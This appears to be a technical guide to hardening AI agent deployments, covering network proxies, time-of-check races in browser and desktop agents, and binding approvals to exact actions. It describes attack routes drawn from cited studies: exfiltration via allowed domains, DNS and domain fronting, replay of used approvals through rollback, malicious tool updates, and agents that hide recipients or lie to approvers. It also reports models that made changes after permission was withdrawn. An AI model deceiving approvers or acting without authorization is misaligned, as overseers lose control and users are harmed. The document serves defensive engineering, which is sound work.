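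Services that host public content are harder to restrict. An agent may need `github.com` to download code, but anyone can create an account there and receive data through it. Docker and Anthropic warn against allowing broad domains without considering this risk. A rule that allows only one repository's path is safer than one that allows the whole site. A mirror that only serves downloads is safer still, provided it doesn't forward requests for arbitrary names.

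If the agent has to write somewhere that outsiders can read, there is no known way to fully prevent leaks. The proxy can search the body of each request for passwords and other recognisable secrets, but a program can encode or encrypt them first. The deployer can reduce the risk by withholding confidential data from that agent or having a person review what it publishes.

Domain fronting is another way to misuse an allowed name. When several websites share a provider's servers, a program can give the proxy an allowed site's name and put a different site's name in its encrypted request. The provider may then deliver the request to the second site. This weakness affects proxies that don't decrypt traffic, though Docker describes it more broadly as "inherent to HTTPS proxying". A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

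### What happens outside the proxy

A network check can't stop an agent from deleting a project or doing other damage that stays on the machine. Preventing that damage requires file restrictions, a check on system calls or a disposable copy of the environment.

Looking up a domain name can also leak data, even if the agent never connects to the site, because the name can contain information and the lookup may pass it to a server that an attacker controls. The fix is to block direct lookups from the sandbox and let the proxy resolve a name only after approving it. Claude Code's sandbox does this and also blocks other traffic that doesn't use TCP, including `ping`.

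The owner of an approved domain name can still point it at an internal address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to the machine itself or to certain special addresses, including one from which programs on cloud servers can often obtain credentials. It still permits private addresses on a company network. Codex also blocks private addresses by default, but OpenAI describes the check as best effort because the name may resolve differently when the connection opens. This is another TOCTOU flaw, and the fix is to look up the name once and connect to the address that passed the check.

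Programs can also communicate through Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same computer. Access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives a program control of the host. The deployer should block these sockets except where a task needs one. On Linux, Claude Code can block them only if the user has installed an optional filter.

The container around the whole agent needs its own list of approved hosts to cover local tools that run outside the sandbox, such as Claude Code's web fetch tool.

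No proxy or other check on the deployer's network can control what a remote tool does with the data it receives. If an MCP server on another company's machine sends an email, the deployer's network carries only the request to that server. The deployer can still refuse the tool call or give the server a credential with few permissions. Hosted web searches don't cross the deployer's network at all. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to injected text, although OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

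### The cost of decrypting traffic

Some programs reject the proxy's certificates. If a program keeps its own list of trusted issuers, the deployer can add the proxy to it. Other programs accept only a particular certificate or key, which is called certificate pinning. There is no general way for the proxy to inspect their traffic without changing the program, so the deployer has to either block the connection or allow it to one specific host without decrypting it. Running the program outside the sandbox would also remove the domain check.

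Decryption also makes the proxy a valuable target, since it handles passwords, source code and private messages in readable form. If it logs full requests, the log will contain those secrets too. Anyone who steals the key it uses to issue certificates can impersonate websites to every program that trusts those certificates. The deployer can limit the damage by creating a separate key for each sandbox, keeping the matching certificate out of the user's normal browser, and recording decisions without request bodies.

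AgentBouncer may also pass web addresses and request bodies to a language model. If a script tries to steal a file that the agent never read, the arbiter can block the transfer, but the model's provider may already have received the contents. Joos and Pradel assume that the provider is trustworthy. A deployer who can't trust the provider could run the arbiter locally or use fixed rules to decide such requests. An attacker can also use the request body to send text to the arbiter, which is another reason to apply fixed refusals first.

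A decrypting proxy can also protect credentials. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real access token, and its proxy inserts the token in requests to approved hosts. A malicious script then can't steal the token by reading its environment, though it can still send requests that use the token's permissions. The deployer should name the hosts for each token, or the proxy will insert it in requests to every domain on the allowed list. This feature depends on an experimental setting that decrypts requests but doesn't filter their content, so the proxy doesn't check whether they carry stolen data.

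## Acting on state that has changed since the agent looked

A network proxy can confirm that a purchase request goes to an approved shop, but not that the price is still the one the agent saw. After an agent looks at a page or record, its model takes several seconds to choose an action, and prices, layouts and permissions can change in that time. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The time between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. By comparison, the races on system-call arguments that Watson exploited lasted less than a millisecond.

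### The same action with a different target

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define this flaw formally for agents that operate a browser. In their notation, `s_c` is the state of the page at check time, when the agent observes it, and `s_u` is the state at use time, when the action reaches the page. `Bind(a, s)` stands for the concrete element or value that an action `a` refers to in state `s`. An agent is vulnerable when both of these conditions hold:

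- `s_c ≠ s_u`: the page has changed.
- `Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)`: the same action now refers to a different target.

The second condition matters more, because pages change constantly and most changes have nothing to do with the pending action.

On one test page, the user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to click the purchase button, but the price rises to $700 while the model is still working. The button looks the same and has not moved, but clicking it now buys a ticket over the user's limit. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no later chance to notice. A dispatch hook would not catch this unless it looked up the price itself, because clicking the purchase button fits the task.

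The definition fits expired login codes less well, because the agent submits exactly the code it intended to but the server no longer accepts it. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ask whether every condition that justified the action still holds, a broader test that covers both cases. They call it a decision conflict if one of those conditions has become false, and a version conflict if something has merely changed, in which case the action may still be right.

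### Ten browser agents and fourteen cases

Jiang and colleagues built nine pages and tested ten popular open-source agents on them and on five real websites. The tests covered three types of change.

| Type of change | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link, a carousel rotates, a late advertisement displaces an item | eBay and Amazon carousels | 7 of 10 |
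| Data | Ticket price, share price, remaining stock, auction bid | Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheets document | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | One-time password, CAPTCHA with a time limit | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven of the ten agents failed all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed every layout case but failed on at least two other types of change.

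Those three agents bind a click to an element of the page, such as a particular link, instead of a position on the screen. If an advertisement pushes the link down, the click still goes to the link. If the link disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. An agent that clicks at coordinates activates whatever is there when the click arrives. How an agent targets its clicks matters more than what it reads. Midscene, for example, can read the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

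Binding to an element can't help when the target is right but the reason for the action is out of date. The agent buying the plane ticket clicks the correct button, but the price has changed. Similarly, an agent entering an expired password types it into the correct field.

The results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would in ordinary use, because the built pages changed on a fixed schedule and the results record only whether each agent failed a case. Some of the real-site failures were also mild. On Yahoo Finance, for instance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since been updated. But a page's layout can shift without an attack. On the Forbes home page, Jiang and colleagues observed an advertisement that loaded late and partly covered the area where an agent would click.

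### Validating the page just before the click

Their proposed defence, pre-execution validation, checks for changes immediately before each action:

1. When the agent observes the page, the defence attaches two monitors built into the browser. MutationObserver records added or removed elements, changed text and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's destination. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements.
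2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
3. Just before the action, the defence reads the records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the defence aborts the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this defence to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the fourteen cases ten times. The agent failed in at least one run of every case without the defence and in no runs with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

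The automation software still sends the check and the click as separate commands, and the browser reports changes with a slight delay. This leaves about 0.13 seconds in which the page can change undetected before the click. In a stress test, Jiang and colleagues timed page changes to hit that window, knowing only that the agent usually planned for 10 to 15 seconds. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one.

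Those rates are lower than their simplified model implies. If planning times are spread evenly over five seconds, the best-timed change should hit a 0.13-second window about 2.6% of the time. Real planning times are less regular, which may explain the difference. The low rates also depend on the page being unable to detect when the agent is about to act. Even 0.2% could be too high for an irreversible payment on a site that many agents visit.

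### What aborting on any change costs

An agent that never acted would also trigger 0% of the cases, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agent completed with the defence on, or how often the defence stopped a harmless action. They acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other routine updates can cause needless pauses. On a home page with a carousel that rotates every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might never be able to click anything. In the password case, aborting prevents the submission of an expired code but doesn't log the user in.

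A narrower check would cover only what the action depends on, such as the button's identity and position and the price in the user's instruction. This would let the agent ignore the carousel, but the deployer would have to specify the relevant facts for each kind of action.

The monitors can also miss changes that matter. ResizeObserver reports an element's size, not its position, so it doesn't react when a button moves without changing size. MutationObserver may detect the cause, such as a new banner above the button, but by design it ignores some style changes that can also move elements. To close this gap, the check can look up which element is at the click position just before the click and compare it with the intended one. The monitors also don't cover embedded frames from other sites, which often contain advertisements. The comparison at the click position would at least show when such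 a frame covers the target.

Monitoring the page can't detect another window that opens on top of the browser. Xu's defence for desktop agents takes a second screenshot before each click and compares it with the first, checking the area around the target and then the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new entries in the list of open windows. It stopped the click in all 180 trials in which a new window appeared during planning. Without the defence, 75 of 180 clicks in matching trials went to the wrong window. But when a button's function changed and its appearance didn't, the defence missed the change in nearly every trial. An agent that uses a browser on a desktop therefore needs both page monitoring and a desktop check.

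Xu recorded no false alarms, but ran only 30 trials without an attacker. The defence aborts if more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target change noticeably, so a video playing in another window would probably block every click.

Neither defence can detect a change that exists only on the server. If the ticket's price rises but the open page doesn't refresh, the page and the screenshot both stay the same, and the agent buys the ticket at the new price.

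### After the check fails

Taking a new observation and letting the model decide again takes as long as the first decision, and the page can change again in that time. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this approach in *One Step, Four Clocks* with a 27-billion-parameter model that had to click a moving balloon. When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, the original click still hit it in all 100 trials. Restarting the model after each detected movement added so much delay that every trial failed.

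An alternative to restarting is to keep the decision and update only the outdated detail. Just before the action, the program takes the balloon's position from the newest screenshot and corrects the click, which takes about a thousandth of a second. This way, the agent hit the balloon in all 100 trials at 2 pixels per second and again at 4, where both the original click and a restart always missed. When a login code changed only once during planning, the new code stayed valid, so restarting worked in 98 of 100 trials and updating worked in all 100.

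Updating the details doesn't help if the decision itself is wrong. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reverses while the model is planning, so the agent has to decide again and choose the opposite action. Similarly, with the $700 ticket, replacing the old price with the new one would make the record correct, but the agent would still be making a purchase the user had forbidden.

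The program that makes the updates needs separate code for each kind of task, and Chen and Wang tested it on simple tasks. It also changes an action after the model has proposed it, so any check that approved the old arguments has to run again on the new ones.

### Gaps between separate tool calls

The same flaw can extend over several steps. An agent might find a free calendar slot with one tool call, then try to book it with another after a colleague has taken it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first dedicated study of TOCTOU flaws in agents, examined this gap between calls. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls, covering banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. From each task's reference solution, they judged that 56 contained a read followed by an action that relied on it.

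Lilienthal and Hong then tried to find such sequences automatically. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and labelled each ordered pair of tools as risky or safe, and a monitor looked for the risky pairs. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. They attribute the low scores to missing context, because whether a write relies on an earlier read often depends on the task as well as the tools.

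A second defence rewrote the user's request. For example, "check if the file exists, then open it" became a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The requests were already specific, so the agent had little choice of tools even after the rewrite. If the only available tools read and write separately, rewording the request cannot combine those steps.

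The paper also reports that all its defences together reduced vulnerable executed runs from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five. An executed run is the sequence of calls the agent carried out after the monitor had stopped or replaced some of them. A plan, by contrast, is the sequence the agent proposes, and Lilienthal and Hong labelled the plans by hand.

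The paper does not explain why 55 vulnerable plans would lead to only eight vulnerable runs. The automatic monitor may have counted the vulnerable runs. It found 14% of the vulnerable plans, and 14% of 55 is about eight. If it did count the runs, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable ones. Both also count sequences in which a change could do harm, whether or not a change occurred, so neither is a rate of successful attacks.

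The third defence, fused tools, replaces a risky pair of calls with one tool that performs both operations, so the model no longer has to run between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

That reduction may overstate the protection. In one logged run, the agent had to find the channel where a colleague had asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It listed the channels, read their messages and proposed the reply's text and destination. The monitor then replaced the sending tool with a fused one that listed the channels again before sending. The new list had no logged effect on the reply, which still relied on the earlier reads. A fused tool therefore needs to compare the new result with the old one and stop if a relevant fact has changed. It must also run both operations as one transaction, or another program can still make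 a change during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly. Rashidi's July 2026 review lists only *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents* under this type of flaw. Xu's desktop tests and those of Chen and Wang use different tasks and agents. They support the general finding that planning time causes errors, but they don't confirm the figures for fused tools or browser validation.

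### Repairs in order of strength

The strongest fix is an atomic operation, in which the service checks the condition and performs the action with no chance for a change in between. For the plane ticket, the agent would send a request to buy at no more than $600, and the airline's server would compare the current price with that limit and charge the card in one transaction. The model can take any amount of time before the request, because the price it saw earlier no longer determines whether the purchase is allowed.

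Many services don't offer such an operation but do support a conditional write, which succeeds only if the record's version number hasn't changed since the agent read it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of check on sixteen database operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They made another program's change happen at the most dangerous moment for each check.

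| Check | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Recheck, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version number, tested within the write | 0% | 80% |
| The deciding facts, tested within the write | 0% | 0% |

The version check blocks so many harmless changes because any edit to a record changes its version. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. In their simulations, a rule that made the agent start again after any version change prevented every invalid action but also discarded every valid one.

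Testing the deciding facts avoids this only if the developer has listed all of them. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five hazards that their rules did not mention, and the fact-based check let all five through. The version check stopped three because those changes affected the record itself. It missed the other two because the changes were in different tables, such as when a new job started to use a file just before the agent deleted it.

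Adding a search for such jobs to the delete command did not fully solve the problem, because the search could miss a new job that was still being saved when the command started. In that situation, all 100 deletions went wrong. The deletions were safe once both programs had to take the same lock before making their changes. Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap in the refund example when the limit was in a separate system. After the limit had changed, checking only the order's version let through all 100 refunds, while also checking the limit's version stopped them all.

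The runtime has to record which version the model saw. When Zheng, Long and colleagues let the models supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models gave a different number from the one they had seen and it happened to match the new version. When the runtime recorded the numbers, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes.

A blocked write should also return the condition that failed and the current value. Models given both tried the unsafe write again in 1.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% when the notice stated only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. These were small open models, so more capable ones may react differently.

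If the service can't test anything itself, as with most websites, the best option left is to recheck just before use. In the table, rechecking does no better than not checking, because the change always arrived between the recheck and the write. But when changes came at random times, in the busiest conditions, up to 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe, compared with at most 0.2% after a recheck. A recheck therefore protects well against changes that happen by chance, but poorly against someone who can time the change.

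The weakest repair is a warning in the prompt. In the browser study, telling the agent to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect, and the agent still triggered 100% of the cases. But a case counts as triggered whether the agent fails in one run out of ten or in all ten, so the warning may have prevented some failures without changing the result.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison using a much stronger model. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the model viewed it. It succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks without help and in 2 of 16 with a reminder to check and a link to the original record. When the confirmation page showed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

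The same model handled insurance claims without help, looking up the changed policy and approving the right amount in all ten tasks. The instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to look. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 claims right on its own and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. Showing the current value at the last step is therefore more dependable than asking the model to look for it. The value can still change in the few seconds the model takes to respond, so an action that can't be undone also needs a condition that the service tests when it carries out the request.

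## Making sure what runs is what was approved

An approval can go out of date before the action is carried out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that is allowed to approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when it was given and nobody has tampered with it, but it no longer covers the claim.

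A decision can come from a person who clicks a button or from a policy, such as a rule in a pre-tool hook. Some time always passes between the decision and dispatch, perhaps a few milliseconds, or several weeks if the user has told the agent to always allow a certain command. Approval binding ties each decision to one exact action, so a different action needs a new decision.

Suppose a user approves the command `./deploy.sh staging`, which publishes a website to a test server. Any of the following can change before it runs.

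| What can differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Arguments | `staging` becomes `production` |
| The script | Someone edits `deploy.sh` |
| Files the script reads | A configuration file now names another server |
| The tool's own code | An update changes the tool that runs the command |
| Who is asking | A subagent or a later session reuses the approval |
| How often it runs | The agent retries after a timeout and deploys twice |
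| Permission | The user withdraws the approval before the command starts |

### Seventeen flaws in released products

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reviewed 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that have since been fixed. In each case, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover.

In five of the 17 advisories, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script, the program that a command name referred to, or the policy itself. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product had recorded or displayed too little, so an approval for a command in one directory also worked in another, or an approval for a file transfer also worked on a different machine. The vendors classified four of the five as TOCTOU flaws and none of the twelve, so a reviewer who looks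 only for races would miss most of these flaws. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the review doesn't show how common such flaws are elsewhere.

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) reproduced both kinds of flaw in released software. In Agno, a framework for building agents, an administrator approved a transfer of 20 units to a known supplier. The user who had started the task wasn't allowed to approve transfers, but could continue the run with a transfer of 2,000 units to another account. Agno executed it under the administrator's approval. When Kumar added a check that compared the arguments at dispatch with the approved ones, the altered transfer failed and the original one still worked. In OpenClaw 2026.2.23, the approval request showed only part of a shell command. The next release checks the whole command and refuses a request that leaves part of it out.

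### Which runtimes bind an approval to its arguments

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, define seven properties that an approval needs in order to protect against a compromised agent:

- **Independence:** the agent cannot produce the approval itself.
- **Effect binding:** the approval covers one exact action.
- **Single use:** the approval expires, and it works at most once.
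- **Trusted display:** code outside the agent's control draws the request from the action.
- **Proof:** a third party can verify later what the user's device approved.
- **Limited scope:** a standing approval leaves open only the fields that the user agreed to, within limits.
- **Flood resistance:** the agent cannot get its way by asking many times.

They then audited ten agent runtimes. For most, they paused a run at an approval and tried to change the arguments, reuse the approval or create many requests. The table shows the results for binding and single use.

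| Runtime | Binds the approval to exact arguments | Approval works only once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Not after a rollback |
| Google ADK | Yes, unless someone can write to its session store | Not after a rollback |
| LangGraph | No | Not after a rollback |
| Agno | No | Not after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI | No | Not after a rollback |
| CrewAI, approval hook | No, a later hook can change them | Yes |
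| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| OpenClaw (code review only) | Partly | Partly |

The tenth runtime, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

When a run resumes, LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved state, and Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. Anyone who can change that data can therefore change the approved action. How serious this is depends on who has access. In LangGraph's server, Kumar could substitute an action when the access rules let someone other than the approver update the paused run, but not when a rule blocked such updates. Kodathala and colleagues found the same flaw in Agno 3.1.3, although Kumar had listed only versions up to 3.0.9 as affected.

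To fix this, the software that asks for approval can keep its own copy of the call and execute that copy. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU that works this way. The agent proposes a call and receives only an identifier. After the user approves, the agent sends back the identifier and ASU runs the stored call. If the agent also sends arguments that differ from the stored ones, ASU refuses to run the call.

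### How a rollback revives a used approval

Many runtimes save a run's state at intervals so that it can continue after a crash or return to an earlier point. In five of the audited runtimes, that state also records whether an approval has been used. If someone restores a state saved just after the approval, the call is recorded as approved but not yet run, so the runtime executes it again. Restoring the state does not undo the payment or deletion that was already made. The approval has no number or expiry time of its own to show that it has been used.

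*ACRFence* (2026) tested checkpoint restores with Claude Code running a Qwen model. The agent committed an operation twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without a restore. An employee who can rewind the agent could also do this deliberately, returning to the moment after a manager approved a deletion and reusing that approval for something else.

The fix is to keep the list of used approvals in a separate store that a restore doesn't touch. Binding each approval to its exact action also prevents it from being reused for a different action.

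### Drawing the approval screen from the real action

Binding doesn't help if the approver has misunderstood the action. Many systems show the approver the agent's own description of the action, and a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part.

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent's email also included a hidden copy to another address, which the agent didn't mention. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers, since some products now use a model for this job. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card listing both recipients, which trusted code had generated from the actual call.

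Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when given the card, but none when given the description. Placeholder text in the test messages, which the models flagged as suspicious, caused most of these refusals. Excluding the refusals it caused, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the figures apply only to automated approvers.

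The runtime audit shows why display and binding need separate checks. MCP's Python SDK passed the binding test because it keeps the arguments on the server, but the server also writes the message the user sees. In another test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the user's side accepted.

A trustworthy card needs more than the raw arguments, because an attacker can choose some of their contents. ASU's card follows these rules:

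- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target.
- It makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a warning and a way to expand them.
- It keeps argument names apart from its own labels, so that an argument can't imitate one.
- It flags any command that contains program code.
- It marks the agent's explanation as untrusted and hides it until the user opens it.

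The last rule matters if the approver tends to believe the agent. In simulations where the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% succeeded when the approver saw the card and compared it with the task. A simulated approver who believed any text from the agent did no better with the card until the researchers removed the agent's explanation, which cut the attack success rate to 5%.

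ASU shows its card on the user's phone, which signs the approval. In almost every test, this was no safer than showing a trusted card on the agent's own machine. But none of the tests compromised that machine's display, which is the attack a separate phone is meant to guard against.

### Files behind the approved file

Approving a script's exact contents does not cover the files that the script reads. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this matters in the history of 20 public code repositories. For each repository, Hossen chose a file that a reviewer might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and worked out which other files the run would read. Of 542 changes that affected at least one of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. A check on the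 approved file alone would have missed all 296 changes, which were ordinary changes by developers.

In a demonstration on a local copy of one repository, a policy program decided how many people had to approve a high-risk change, using a number stored in a separate settings file. Changing that number from 1 to 0 removed the requirement without changing the approved program.

The simplest fix is to approve a commit (a snapshot of the whole repository) and run exactly that snapshot. This doesn't suit a standing approval, because any later change to the repository would end it. For a standing approval, the check can instead store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do) of each file the run reads.

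The difficult part is finding all the files. Hossen carefully reviewed the 30 draft lists, changed 12 and gave up on seven others. Codex CLI and Claude Code calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 cases, but they didn't always choose the same files. For one deployment with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from text files, 16 runs produced five different selections. Two of those selections left out all 42 Terraform files, and the resulting record didn't show the omission.

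Hossen therefore recommends that the check calculate the hash itself and get the list from a source it can verify. That source could be a reviewed list in the repository, a rule that covers whole directories, or a saved Terraform plan, which contains the configuration Terraform read. The agent's list can still serve as a suggestion for the check to compare with that source.

### The tool's code behind its name

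Users usually allow a tool by name, and the name stays the same when the developer updates the tool. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, found that permissions survived code changes in all seven agent products they tested, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They installed harmless tools, then updated them to do the same job but also attempt a forbidden action, such as sending out a test password. The forbidden action succeeded in 97.6% of cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 95.9%.

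The figures show that little prevented the attacks once the new code was in place. They don't measure how often such attacks happen, because the researchers wrote the tools and installed the updates themselves. Asking the user to confirm every call doesn't help, because the call looks the same before and after the update.

Kan and colleagues recommend tying the permission to a hash of the tool's code and of the packages it depends on. Every update then needs a new review, even one that fixes a security flaw. Skipping review for updates that resemble the approved version is unsafe unless the similarity limit is strict, and in their test a limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

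The new review can also fail. A language model that read the code rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates, but only 6.7% after the researchers obfuscated them. A deployer can refuse all obfuscated code, but would then lose legitimate tools that are obfuscated. A hash proves only that the code is the version someone examined. That version may still be unsafe, so the tool still needs a sandbox.

When a tool runs on someone else's server, the deployer can't calculate the hash and has to limit the tool's data and credentials instead.

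### When someone withdraws permission

Permission for an action can be withdrawn even when the action, the files and the tool stay the same. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, which involved changing an address, returning an order and cancelling one. The test withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change to the customer's account. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B all went ahead without permission in all three tasks. The benchmark still gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database. When the service checked the permission as part of making the change, no unauthorised change went through.

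The withdrawal came after the agents' last chance to notice it, so more careful models would not have helped. A larger test gave the agents more opportunity to react. Each model faced 36 cases in which permission or another condition changed during the task. Without a signal, GPT completed 25 of them with an unauthorised change and Sonnet completed 30. When the service sent a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. A tool for looking up the current status reduced GPT's number to 2 but Sonnet's only to 22, because Sonnet used the tool after the change in only 12 cases. As with the clinic bookings, notifying the agent worked better than relying on it to check.

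As with a changed price, the service itself has to check the permission in the same transaction that makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate check just beforehand missed every withdrawal of permission that arrived between the check and the change. Using a single transaction is straightforward if one service holds both the permission and the data.

If separate services hold the permission and the record, the approval service can issue a short-lived grant that names the exact action, the version of the record it applies to, an expiry time and a single-use number. The data service uses up the grant in the same transaction as the change. Withdrawing the permission does not stop a grant already issued, so the grant's lifetime limits the delay before a withdrawal takes effect. If a grant lasts `τ` seconds and each service's clock is within `ε` seconds of the correct time, the change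 can happen at most `τ + 2ε` seconds after the grant is issued. If the lifetime is very short, grants can expire before they reach the data service. In one heavily loaded test on a desktop computer, almost no grants lasting 100 milliseconds arrived in time.

The service must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose a record is now at version 8. An approval for version 7 is still valid, but the one for version 8 has been withdrawn. If the service checked separately whether a valid approval exists and whether any approval matches version 8, both checks would pass, even though the change to version 8 is no longer approved.

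### A worked approval record

These repairs can be combined in one record. Suppose the user approves `./deploy.sh staging`, and the script reads one settings file. A gateway that the agent can't modify calculates

`h = H(tool name, H(tool code), arguments, H(deploy.sh), H(settings.yml))`

where `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256. It then stores `h` with a single-use number `n` and an expiry time `t`. When the agent asks to run the command, the gateway takes these steps:

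1. It copies the tool's code and the files to a place where nothing else can change them.
2. It recalculates `h` from the copies and the arguments, and refuses if the result differs.
3. It refuses if `t` has passed.
4. It marks `n` as used, in a single operation that can succeed for only one request.
5. It runs the command from the copies.

The table shows how the record handles different substitutions.

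| Substitution | Stopped? | Reason or further repair |
|---|---|---|
| Different arguments | Yes | The hash changes |
| Edited script or settings file | Yes | The hash changes, and the command runs from the checked copies |
| Updated local tool | Yes | The hash covers its code |
| Second use of the record | Yes | `n` is spent, provided a rollback cannot restore it |
| Use after the deadline | Yes | `t` has passed |
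| Second record for the same approval | No | Count uses of the approval itself |
| Another user, agent or session | No | Add their identities to the hash |
| Another directory, machine or environment | No | Add these to the hash as well |
| Change to a file missing from the list | No | Use a verified list or a whole commit |
| Withdrawal before the deadline | No | Check the permission as part of the change |
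| Change in a remote record or tool | No | Use a conditional write, and limit the tool's credentials |
| Misleading approval screen | No | Draw the screen from the stored call |

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a similar record with Claude Code. The record covered the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time, but no file contents. When Wang replayed 118 earlier runs, it stopped every case in which another agent or a later session reused an approval. It made almost no difference when an unchanged command had a side effect that the approval didn't mention. In one scenario, the user had approved a particular `git commit` command, and in 9 of 20 runs a script in the project automatically added other edited files to the commit. A hash of that script would detect later changes to it, but if the script was already there when the user approved the command,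 only a fuller display or a sandbox could help.

The gateway must also write the same action in the same way each time before hashing it. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's open-source approval system writes some decimal numbers in Python's own format, so a checker in another programming language would calculate a different hash for three of their five sample numbers. This error is safe because it leads to a refusal, but it would block a valid approval.

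### Reserving an action before dispatch

If the gateway marks an approval as used only after the tool reports success, a crash before then leaves the approval available for a second run. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a dispatch reservation. The system checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can also verify proofs. If the rules allow the call, the system records a reservation before it starts the tool, and from that moment a single-use action is no longer available. Afterwards it records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.

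When an outcome is unknown, LEANGUARD keeps the reservation and does not retry automatically. For example, if a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. In simulated customer service tasks, agents without LEANGUARD carried out at least 33 calls that its rules forbade. Agents with it still requested forbidden calls, but it blocked all of them. These tests didn't measure the reservations separately.

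Single-use numbers alone do not prevent a retry from repeating an approved action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent asks again. If the system remembers only which numbers it has seen, it may issue a new number for the same approval and pay twice. Across 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents often repeated equivalent calls.

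Xu and colleagues therefore keep a permanent record of each approval as it moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed". Only one request can move an approval to "prepared", even if several workers try at once. The same record determines whether a withdrawal came before or after preparation. If it came before, the action can't start, and if it came after, the action continues.

The record also allows safe retries. During preparation, the system creates an idempotency key, an identifier it sends with the first request and every retry. A payment service that supports such keys recognises a repeated request and returns the earlier result without paying again. If the service doesn't support them, the system can still limit how often it sends the request, but it can't guarantee a single payment. In that case, it should check whether the payment exists or ask a person before retrying.

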